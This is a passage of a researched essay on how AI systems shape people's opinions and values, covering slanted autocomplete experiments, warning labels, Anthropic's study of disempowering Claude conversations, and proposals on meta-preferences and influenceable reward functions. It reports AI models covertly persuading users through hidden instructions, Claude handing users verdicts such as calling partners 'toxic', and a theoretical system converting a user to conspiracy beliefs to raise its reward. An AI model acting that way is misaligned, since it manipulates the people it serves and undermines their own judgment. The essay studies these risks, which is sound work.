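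One check is to have a second interviewer question the same person. The results described here for recommenders, reward models and the moral graph all come from one round of elicitation per person, so they can't show whether a second interviewer would have got the same answer. Rahman's participants also each interacted with only one model. They answered again without AI, but about a different dilemma and within the same study.

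Using models from different companies might not be enough, since ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini moved people in much the same direction. It would be better to also vary the interviewer's instructions. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, reports that different instructions can dramatically change how an interviewer behaves and what it asks.

Researchers could have two interviewers with different instructions question the same people a month apart and write a values card each time. They could then check whether one person's two cards are more alike than the cards of two strangers who had the same interviewer. If the strangers' cards were more alike, the cards would depend more on the interviewer than on the person.

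Even a faithful record of someone's values may not help a system choose for her. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) found that giving a language model a person's hour-long interview did not improve its predictions of her value-laden decisions. Guessing the majority's answer worked just as well. The interviews did help the model identify people's personality types, so they contained some information about people, but not the kind that helped predict these decisions.

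Questions about the particular case seem to work better. MovieLens members could predict how much they would like a given film, and verdicts on Blair's car dilemmas were easiest to predict from verdicts on other car dilemmas. But a system that asks such questions is again asking about first-order preferences, and the answers may again depend on how it asks.

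## Biased writing assistants and warnings that do not help

An AI system can change what people think without interviewing them. Many e-mail programs and word processors now suggest how to finish a sentence, and someone who accepts a suggestion, or merely reads it, may end up with a slightly different opinion. She might well want not to be swayed by a biased program. Researchers have tried warning people about the bias, and their results give some idea of how much that wish could protect her.

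### An assistant that finishes the sentence

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. To slant the suggestions, the researchers inserted a hidden instruction before the person's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good for society or why it is bad. They added a similar instruction just before the latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to agree with whatever the writer was arguing.

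People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for it in their posts, and the critical assistant had about as large an effect in the other direction. People's opinions in a later survey also shifted, though less. Among unaided writers, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of people with the favorable assistant.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the discussion, because stating a view beforehand might have committed them to it. The assistant had affected these answers as well, by about 14% of a standard deviation. So people's memories of their earlier opinions are a poor guide to how much those opinions have changed, because the memories can change too.

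Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people each wrote an essay about standardized testing. One group wrote unaided. A second received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, slanted in favor of testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third read a list of the model's arguments before writing but received no suggestions. Everyone then gave opinions on testing and on unrelated topics that helped hide the study's purpose.

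On a five-point scale, the people with the slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the unaided writers. That is equivalent to almost half of them moving one step, such as from "not sure" to leaning yes. The people who had read the list moved less, so the arguments alone don't explain the effect.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. These people chose to ignore the assistant, so they may have differed from the rest to begin with. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably started out further from its position than average, which would tend to hide a shift.

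In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote anything. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, when a participant typed "In my view," the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants' opinions again moved toward the assistant's side, while the control group's didn't move.

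Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, or infer their opinions from it, as Strandberg's participants seem to have done with altered survey forms. Or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily afterward. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, describes how writers stop searching their own memories for ideas and instead evaluate and develop what the assistant presents. Even a woman who rejects every suggestion about fracking and water pollution has therefore spent ten minutes thinking about water pollution. This change in how people write could contribute to any of the effects Williams-Ceci proposes.

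### Telling people about the slant

The second experiment also tested whether telling people the assistant was biased would protect them. The researchers told some participants before they started writing and others immediately afterward. According to Dolan, neither reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci's team had expected the warning to work, because similar warnings help against misinformation and because people rarely noticed the slant by themselves. About three quarters of participants given the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking.

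News reports differ on what the warning said. Science News compares it to the general disclaimer that a chatbot can make mistakes. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says that the team told people the AI would be biased, or had been, and that "nothing helped." A vague disclaimer would be easy to ignore, but it is more surprising that people who knew of the bias changed their views as much as people who didn't.

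Other recent studies found the same gap between recognizing an influence and resisting it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warning labels on a chatbot instructed to treat the user's side of a personal conflict as justified. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people whose AI adviser tailored its responses to their context reported feeling more influenced than others did, but noticing this didn't seem to help them resist.

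However, warnings have worked in several experiments where a chatbot openly argued with people about politics. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw a label identifying it as AI, and others also saw its actual instructions, which included concealing its aim to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) gave some of its 3,208 American participants a short general warning that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) told Americans that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed.

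| What people learned | Kind of AI system | Reduction in the shift |
|---|---|---|
| It is biased | Writing assistant | None found |
| It is an AI | Chatbot arguing for a policy | None |
| It is an AI with instructions to persuade them | Chatbot arguing for a policy | 50% |
| Such systems can have instructions to persuade | Chatbot arguing against their view | 48% |
| Its training data favor the opposing party | Chatbot correcting their view | 28% |

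The label saying only that the chatbot was an AI probably failed because 98% to 99% of participants knew this even without the label. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels also failed to make written messages less persuasive, although nearly 95% of participants believed the labels that named an author. Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that regulators should also require providers to disclose a persuasive system's aim.

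It is harder to explain why warnings helped against chatbots but not against the writing assistant. They may have helped a little against the writing assistant, but the experiment was too small to show it. Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments. One divided 1,216 people into three groups, and the general warning reduced the shift by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, just short of statistical significance. The other had 1,992 participants and showed a clear reduction. Williams-Ceci's team had fewer participants, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

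The other possibility is that people defend themselves against a chatbot by arguing back. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who got the stronger of two warnings wrote more and argued more, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also reported more counterarguing when they had seen the chatbot's instructions. Someone using autocomplete has nobody to argue with, because the suggestion completes her own sentence. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work if it appeared alongside each suggestion. That might help, but timing can't be the whole explanation, since Orchinik and Rand showed their warning only before the conversation. Nobody has tested the same warning on both chatbots and autocomplete.

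### Slant that nobody asked for

In all of these experiments, researchers gave the AI system a side to take or defend. But AI systems can also change people's opinions with text they write without being given a side. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, some read summaries that GPT-4o wrote with instructions to act as a historian and teacher, and the rest read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

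Afterward, everyone answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

The ordinary summaries moved readers by only a tenth of a point, about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. Shu and colleagues found no reliable difference between the ordinary summaries and Wikipedia when they analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. The comparison also can't show which text was slanted, since a neutral account might lie on either side of Wikipedia's. Still, it shows that where someone reads about a strike may slightly change her view of strikes, even if nobody is trying to persuade her.

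This kind of influence is difficult to warn people about. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure worked by revealing an aim, but GPT-4o had no instruction to favor a side, so there was no such aim to disclose. A general warning about one-sided text would still apply, but these researchers didn't test one.

Deliberate persuasion can have much larger effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems moved people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, and raised more than three times as much for a charity as professional canvassers did. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

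### What the wish not to be swayed can do

These studies measured opinions on issues, which are at most first-order preferences between policies. None measured second-order preferences or established whether participants objected to being influenced. Still, many people would presumably say they don't want a program's hidden slant to shape their view of the death penalty. The warning experiments suggest that having such a wish is not enough to prevent the influence. The warned writers had the information they needed to be on guard, but their opinions still shifted. Even in the chat experiments, at least half of the shift remained despite warnings.

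Frankfurt's unwilling addict can't make his second-order volition prevail either, but he feels the craving and knows what he is fighting. A writer whose opinion of fracking has moved half a point feels nothing comparable. She has reasons for her opinion and probably doesn't think the assistant influenced either. To correct for its influence, she would have to know how far her opinion had moved, and she can't learn that from a warning.

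If a suggestion raises an argument a person had never considered, and she thinks it over and finds it sound, she may be glad to have changed her mind, even if someone slanted the assistant on purpose. She may want to be persuaded only by good reasons. The standardized testing experiment gives some grounds for doubting that participants were persuaded that way, because people who read the arguments as a list changed their views less than people who encountered them while writing. But writing may have made people think harder about the arguments, so the extra shift wasn't necessarily a distortion.

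Warnings serve this more selective wish poorly. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed their chatbot to be truthful, and it argued against beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, 34% of participants gave up their belief completely, compared with 22% of those who got the stronger warning about political bias. If the economists are right, the warning made participants less responsive to good reasons.

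Judging the reasons for themselves may not protect people either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. So a person can want to be persuaded only by good reasons and wrongly believe that she was.

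The researchers could have extended Williams-Ceci's second experiment to find out what participants wanted. They had each person's opinion from weeks earlier and could have shown it to her next to her new one, explained how they had slanted the assistant, and asked which she wanted to keep. If most people went back to the old one, that would suggest they had not wanted the influence. Some might go back only to appear consistent, so the researchers would also need to show old and new answers to people who had changed their minds without an assistant.

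An assistant could also slant what people write about themselves. Suppose someone writes "I want to be a person who" in a journal app, and the app suggests "puts family first". She might come to hold that second-order preference a little more strongly, even if she deletes the suggestion. Nobody has tested this, and such preferences may be firmer than opinions about fracking. But if an assistant later consulted the journal to learn what she wants to want, it would partly be reading its own suggestions.

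Naaman himself writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he knows the idea began with him. This precaution doesn't require him to notice or resist the AI's influence in the moment. It also gives him a record of what he thought beforehand, which is more reliable than his memory.

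## Users who hand value judgments to an assistant

Unlike Naaman, who writes down his own view first, some people ask an AI system to judge, for instance, whether they were wrong to shout at a sister or whether a boyfriend is a bad person. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such requests in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025.

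Two of the four authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, carried out the study at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Outsiders could hardly have obtained such data, but Anthropic was assessing its own product and used its own models to do the rating.

### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are inconsistent with them. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves her toward any of these conditions.

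Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly convince him that the forest is degraded scrubland, which distorts his picture of reality. It might instead pressure him, without his noticing, into ranking economic needs above a forest he cares about, which distorts his value judgment. Or, short of time, he might have the assistant write a public comment that misstates his position, which distorts his action. An assistant would distort his judgment just as much if he supported the development and it pressured him into environmentalism in the same way.

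The paper uses "values" to mean deep guiding principles that hold across situations, and it cites Schwartz, whose scheme the long-running surveys used. These are closer to endorsed commitments than to wants about wants. They serve as an anchor here because the definition makes them the standard for judging everything else.

A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for distortion. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what she understands about her own health. The potential is always there, but a good doctor does nothing to distort the patient's judgment. With an assistant, the potential arises when a user delegates value judgments to it. Actual distortion occurs when she makes a judgment that conflicts with her own values, and the researchers can count it only if the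 conversation contains some sign of it, such as regret.

### How Claude rated the conversations

The rating had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. It kept 110,233 of 1,499,397.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors", such as whether the user was in distress or treated the assistant as an authority.
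3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs of actual distortion.
4. The models summarized the conversations and grouped similar ones, so that the researchers could read descriptions of each group without reading private messages.

These examples, adapted from the instructions to Opus, show how the scale works for value judgments:

| Rating | Example |
|---|---|
| None | A user asks whether to leave a partner, and the assistant asks what matters to her in the relationship |
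| Mild | A user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and the assistant says it was |
| Moderate | Over eight messages about a conflict over a sister's wedding, a user keeps asking whether she is selfish and whether her family is right to be angry |
| Severe | A user asks more than 40 times whether she is a good person, or says she trusts the assistant's judgment more than her own |

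The instructions also distinguish applying a user's standard from supplying one. An assistant that recommends a job because the user said she values stability is applying her standard, but if it recommends the job because it pays more, it is adding its own, unless she has said that pay comes first. Merely agreeing with a moral view the user has already expressed doesn't count as distorting it.

The scale depends heavily on how often and how deferentially a user asks, so a high rating shows that she handed over her judgment but not that the assistant changed it.

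To validate Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater who always answered "mild" on the four-level scale would be within one level of everything except the severe cases. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screening model wrongly discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

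### How often users hand over value judgments

For each kind of distortion, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential in 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 conversations. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a separate summary of the research, gives the individual rates in the first column below. The middle column shows how many moderate and severe conversations were used to describe each kind.

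| | Severe potential | Moderate or severe conversations described | Actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | 7,883 | None found |
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | 7,200 | 0.048% |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 13,172 | 0.018% |

A rate of 1 in 2,100 is about 700 conversations in the whole sample, or 0.65% of those that Opus rated. If 1 in 150 of Opus's ratings wrongly labeled a conversation as severe, those errors would account for the entire figure. The 50 validation conversations are too few to rule this out, especially since the researchers deliberately included many severe ones. The true rate could also be higher, because the screening model discarded some real cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

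Users who handed value judgments to Claude most often wanted verdicts on people in their lives, on their own behavior, or on whether a relationship could work. Nearly all asked directly, with questions like "am I wrong?", and they rarely disagreed with the answers. In one group of conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, without asking what they themselves considered acceptable in a relationship. In another, it described users' affairs as "choosing authenticity".

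One group is especially relevant to second-order preferences. These users asked Claude about their spending, drug use, gaming and careers, and it told them how they should live. According to the summary, they frequently adopted the commitments it prescribed "as their own standards". If so, Claude gave these users standards that they might later apply to their own wants. But a language model wrote the summary, and Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that such summaries didn't always match the conversations.

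Most of the concern was in conversations about personal topics. The potential for some kind of distortion was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. These figures combine all three kinds of distortion, but value judgments probably cluster in the same topics, since few people ask for moral judgments of themselves when they ask about code.

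### The rise during 2025

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked further back using more than 500,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over this period, particularly after May 2025, though it stayed below 10% of conversations. It increased in all three categories, including value judgments.

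The increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it happened gradually over months, whereas a change in the model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Users also discussed personal topics more often, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the rates rose within those topics too.

The people who rate conversations may also have changed. As models improve, users have fewer broken programs to complain about, so a growing share of the conversations they rate may be personal. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their problems. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to a single cause, and their data can't show whether people in general were handing over more value judgments.

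### Users liked these conversations

In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than the average of about 80%, for all three kinds. Sharma and colleagues point out that users gave one rating to a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

The comparison also pools conversations from different months. Overall approval rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% in October 2025, while the flagged conversations became more common, so they come disproportionately from months when overall approval was higher. If they were twice as common from May 2025 onward as before, this alone would put their approval about one percentage point above the average. That could explain a small gap but not a large one. In either case, users evidently didn't dislike these conversations, though they should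 have if they had noticed a distortion and minded it.

Approval was well below average when the classifier detected actual distortion of a value judgment or an action. This is almost true by definition, because the classifier was designed to detect users who expressed regret. The result for value judgments is especially uncertain because the researchers found no genuine case to test the value-judgment classifier on while developing it, so it is unclear what it was detecting.

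### A test of the training signal

If users reward an assistant for giving verdicts, training on their feedback could teach it to give more of them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a reward model that predicts which reply people would prefer. Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for distortion, such as a user asking what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether each reply supported the distortion. If a user asked for a moral verdict, answering directly would count as support, while asking what she valued would not.

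The researchers then drew several replies at random and kept the one the preference model scored highest. The more replies they drew, the more the model's preferences determined the result. Suppose half of all replies are disempowering and the researchers draw four. If the model always scores disempowering replies lower than others, the kept reply will be disempowering only if all four are, which happens (1/2)⁴ ≈ 6% of the time. If the model always scores them higher, the kept reply will be disempowering 94% of the time, and if it is indifferent, 50% of the time.

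Giving Anthropic's preference model more replies to choose from didn't substantially change the share of disempowering ones, much as with the indifferent model. So it didn't reward disempowering replies as strongly as users' thumbs-up ratings might suggest, but training with it wouldn't remove them either.

The judging was noisy, and Opus sometimes classified otherwise identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". Ignoring that difference may be reasonable for a preference model, because a polite disclaimer after a confident verdict probably does little to protect anyone's judgment.

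### Regret as evidence

The study found no actual distortion of value judgments in the 1.5 million conversations, but its method could hardly have detected any.

A case counted as an actual distortion only if the user adopted a value from Claude and later expressed regret or disowned it because of Claude's influence. Opus read each conversation separately, so both had to happen in the same conversation. The results therefore leave out users who came to regret a verdict a month later or complained about it only to a friend.

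A harder problem is that people judge their own past by the standards they have now. Suppose a woman who values family loyalty asks about a brother who never repays his debts. The assistant calls him toxic and says she owes him nothing, so she stops speaking to him. The study's rules would treat her later reactions as follows:

| What happened | What she later tells the assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|
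| She still values loyalty and feels that the assistant talked her out of it | She regrets listening to it | Distortion |
| She still values loyalty and feels that the assistant talked her out of it | Nothing | Unknown |
| The assistant also wore down her belief in loyalty | She feels relieved and says her new view is truly hers | Moral learning |
| She thought it over and changed her mind for good reasons | She feels relieved and says her new view is truly hers | Moral learning |

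The assistant has influenced her most deeply in the third case, yet the rules provide no way to tell that case from the fourth. They even list clarity and relief about a new view as signs of legitimate development. Like the secretly dosed man who wakes up a willing addict, she has no complaint, because the influence also changed the standard she would have used to judge it.

Under the instructions, how a person reached her view matters to some extent, in line with historical accounts of autonomy. It is a good sign if she pushed back and reasoned her way to the new position. But even a poor process can't count as a distortion unless she regrets the result.

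The results for beliefs show how much requiring regret matters. Opus could count a false belief as a distortion without any regret, because it could compare the belief with the facts. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe as actual reality distortion, most users went on believing what Claude had told them, including that the police were spying on them. If the study had required regret for beliefs too, it would have missed most of these cases. Value judgments have no comparable outside check, so the study doesn't count users who remain content with the judgments they took from Claude.

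Sharma and colleagues accept that a person's values can be distorted without her knowing it, and they compare this to people who "lose themselves" in a relationship and recognize it only years later. Those people presumably recognize it because some of their old standards survived, but someone whose standards have changed permanently has no old standards left by which to recognize the distortion.

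Regret can also mislead in the other direction. In about 50 cases, users sent a partner, a relative or someone they were dating a message that Claude had drafted or coached, and then said things like "it wasn't me". Many of these messages had led to rejection or a worse argument. Some users may have known at once that the words were wrong for them, but others might have felt the same message was exactly what they wanted to say if it had worked. Opus has instructions to exclude regret that is only about a bad outcome, but a person who has just been rejected is unlikely to separate regret about the outcome from regret about the words.

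### Whether there were values to distort

The word "authentic" suggests that a person has values of her own before she talks to the assistant, and that the right judgment is the one that fits them. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover her values for herself, a view they connect to the psychologist Carl Rogers's approach to therapy. They conclude that an assistant risks disempowering a person when it substitutes its judgment for hers, even with good intentions.

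The forest example fits this picture because the man already cares about the forest. Many users who ask "am I wrong?" may not have reached any judgment yet, and their values may conflict, as when loyalty to a brother conflicts with self-respect. If a woman works out how to weigh these two values during the conversation, the assistant will influence the result, but it has no earlier judgment to distort. Sending her back to her own values may not tell her how to weigh them, just as wanting to be a good parent doesn't settle the choice between two decent schools.

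This doesn't make every influence acceptable. An assistant that hears only one side of a quarrel and declares the woman's brother toxic has judged him unfairly and on too little evidence. That criticism doesn't depend on knowing her authentic values.

### Wanting to defer

Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Children defer to their parents, patients to doctors, and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority over them. In their framework, deference is a problem when it leads a person to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that conflict with her values. They also suggest that users' approval of the flagged conversations may partly reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

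A wish to defer can be an endorsed commitment. A man who knows that he is unfair when he is angry might decide, on a calm day, to let an assistant judge his replies to his ex-wife before he sends them. If the assistant only asks what feels right to him, it leaves him to decide while angry, which is what he was trying to avoid. He might well tell the assistant that he trusts its judgment more than his own, which is one of the study's examples of severe potential for distortion. That rating would be correct about the potential, but it would not show whether he had thought the arrangement through.

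Other users clearly hadn't chosen to depend on the assistant. In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked for reassurance about their health, relationships, or moral and religious worries, and said things like "I can't help it" and "I know I'm asking again". Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, they apparently objected to their own behavior, and they said so without being surveyed about it. Their remarks are better evidence of a second-order preference than most questionnaire answers, although Claude sometimes prompted them by telling users that they were seeking reassurance.

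A thumbs up could come from the man who had arranged for help with his temper or from someone who was grateful for one more reassurance but wished she could stop asking. One remedy, which earns an assistant credit under the study's instructions, is to ask users whether they want its opinion before giving it. This would help people who had never considered whether they wanted a verdict, but someone who can't stop asking for reassurance would say yes every time.

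## Proposals to build AI on preferences about preferences

A user who asks for reassurance a fifth time and adds "I can't help it" tells the assistant both what she wants and what she thinks of wanting it. Several researchers have proposed ways for an AI system to use remarks like this to correct such requests. These proposals have not been built, unlike the recommenders and interviewers that already ask people about their ideals, so we have to assess them by working through cases.

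### A bias is whatever the person calls a bias

Many methods for learning what a person wants assume that she knows what she wants and tries, more or less competently, to get it. A system built on that assumption has trouble with a smoker who says she wants to quit. It could treat the smoking as her true preference and the statement as a mistake, or the other way round. Watching her for longer doesn't settle the question. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behavior alone can't reveal both what a person wants and how rational she is. The same smoking could come from someone who wants cigarettes and is good at getting them, or from someone who wants to abstain and is bad at it. The system needs a normative assumption to choose between these descriptions.

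*Learning (meta-)preferences*, a 2016 post by Stuart Armstrong, proposes that the person herself should supply the assumption. The system starts from her revealed preferences, meaning the ones her choices imply, and corrects them:

reward = revealed preference + correction for bias

In Armstrong's proposal, a person's higher-order preferences alone determine the correction, and nothing counts as a bias unless she regards it as one at some level. One kind of correction addresses motives that people would rather not have, such as prejudice or worry. The other addresses decisions that fall short of people's deliberative standards, the properties they want their decisions to have, such as consistency over time. Decisions often lack these properties.

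Procrastination is one of his examples. Suppose a novelist is deciding how to spend the morning, with these invented values:

| | Watch videos | Take a walk | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| What her behavior reveals | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| After a 3-point correction for procrastination | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| After an exemption for walks | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Left alone, she watches videos. She considers procrastination a bias, so the assistant takes three points off both videos and walks, and writing then scores highest. But she gets her best ideas on walks, and she wouldn't want to stop procrastinating so completely that she lost those ideas. This preference is third-order because it is about her second-order wish to stop procrastinating. Armstrong suggests that a third-order preference for imagination could overrule part of a second-order preference against procrastination. If the assistant exempts walks from the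 correction for this reason, walking scores highest.

But the walk wins every morning, so she never writes the novel. If the assistant gives back only half of the three points, the walk is worth 3.5 and writing wins every morning instead. She presumably wants some of each, but nothing she has said determines how much. Armstrong would like to weigh the levels against each other but says it isn't clear how, so he lets higher-order preferences take precedence over all lower ones. Under that rule, a passing wish would override a lasting want, the same problem that came up with the frugal woman and the holiday photographs. Six years later, Franklin and colleagues, a group that included Armstrong, wrote that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one. This is surely right, but it again requires a way to weigh the levels against each other.

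Armstrong's other case of a third-order preference concerns consistency. Many people, including most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's students, don't want their choice between two options to depend on an option they won't take. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy will switch to the next one down if the host removes the largest. This breaks the rule, and on reflection he would probably keep his manners and make an exception. Armstrong hopes an AI system could eventually discover both the rule and the exception without help. To do so, it would have to predict an endorsement the guest has never given and may never have thought about.

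Armstrong also worries that the system could manufacture the endorsements it relies on. His remedy is to let it learn only from data it can't influence, such as the person's behavior over the past year. This works only at first, because once the system has been in use for a year, the past year's behavior includes its own influence. If it sticks to older data, that data becomes less accurate as the person changes. Behavior also reveals little about higher-order preferences. Armstrong considers asking which ones the person would have endorsed during that year, but concedes that the system could then influence the answer by choosing the questions.

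Even an honest system would have no reason to correct a willing addict, since he doesn't call his craving a bias. Armstrong lists such addicts among the hard cases and notes that many of them would never have wanted the addiction beforehand. Armstrong's formula leaves that fact out unless the addict himself thinks it matters.

### The ideal behind ideal preferences

One attempt to avoid these levels is to ask what a person would want under ideal conditions, typically with full information, time to think and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues argue that this doesn't avoid meta-preferences, because the conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Someone who insists on calm reflection wants her calm preferences to take priority. Other people feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives, and the paper cites evidence that emotional decisions can be more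 consistent. If a man decides on Saturday night to propose, but has doubts on Monday morning after listing the pros and cons, an assistant that defers to the list favors his calm preferences over his emotional ones.

The argument shows that defining ideal preferences requires some standard for what makes a preference a good guide, but not that the standard has to be a preference. A doctor who wants a patient to understand the risks before she refuses surgery may think that an ignorant choice would probably be worse for her, which is a judgment of the sort Watson ranks above desires. To conclude that the standard should come from the patient's own meta-preferences, we also need the premise that such standards are hers to set. Most people would accept that premise for a personal assistant, though perhaps not for a doctor whose patient prefers not to hear bad news.

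Franklin and colleagues also separate preferences about what to want from preferences about how one comes to want it. A woman may be glad to acquire a love of opera by going to performances but object to acquiring it from subliminal messages. Historical accounts of autonomy draw a similar line but leave a philosopher to decide which processes are acceptable, whereas here the woman decides, and she can do so before she has undergone any of them.

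### Preferences that the system can change

Engineers usually model an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s*′ with some probability, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) scores the result. The reward function stays the same throughout this process, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to let it change.

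They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers whatever affects her evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's action affects the next θ as well as the next state of the world. The same event can therefore receive different rewards under different θ, and the system can influence which reward function the person has next.

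In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone, in which case he returns to normal. Each version of Bob scores the system's actions differently:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score by ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Score by Bob the believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system acts three times and adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each action. Leaving him alone scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 the first time, while he still objects, and then 100 twice, totaling 100. So the system converts him. If only Bob's final judgment counts, the system converts him even if it acts only once, because Bob scores conversion at 100 once he believes, and would have scored inaction at 10 had he been left alone. Carroll and colleagues describe this objective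 as "carte blanche" for influence, and they consider it similar to the standard way of training language models on human feedback.

If only Bob's initial judgment counts, the system leaves ordinary Bob alone. But a Bob who begins as a believer stays one, and if he recovers by chance, the system converts him again. Initial preferences can also commit a person to a life he will later dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and a system serving that ambition keeps him writing poetry long after he comes to dislike it.

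Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find fault with all of them. The most cautious, which is their own, starts by excluding any policy that some version of the person would consider worse than having no system at all. If EU(π, θ) is the expected total score of policy π by the standards of θ, an acceptable policy must satisfy

EU(π, θ) ≥ EU(inaction, θ) for every θ the person could reach.

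From the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

Inaction always passes, because the test compares each policy with inaction. It passes even when it allows harm, as when the system does nothing while Bob's friends draw him into conspiracy theories. Often no other policy passes, because every version of the person that any policy could produce has a veto. For example, teaching ordinary Bob to recognize bad evidence fails the test if Bob the believer would like that even less than being left alone, although the believer will exist only if the system creates him. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion is very conservative, and suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should consider whether to build the system.

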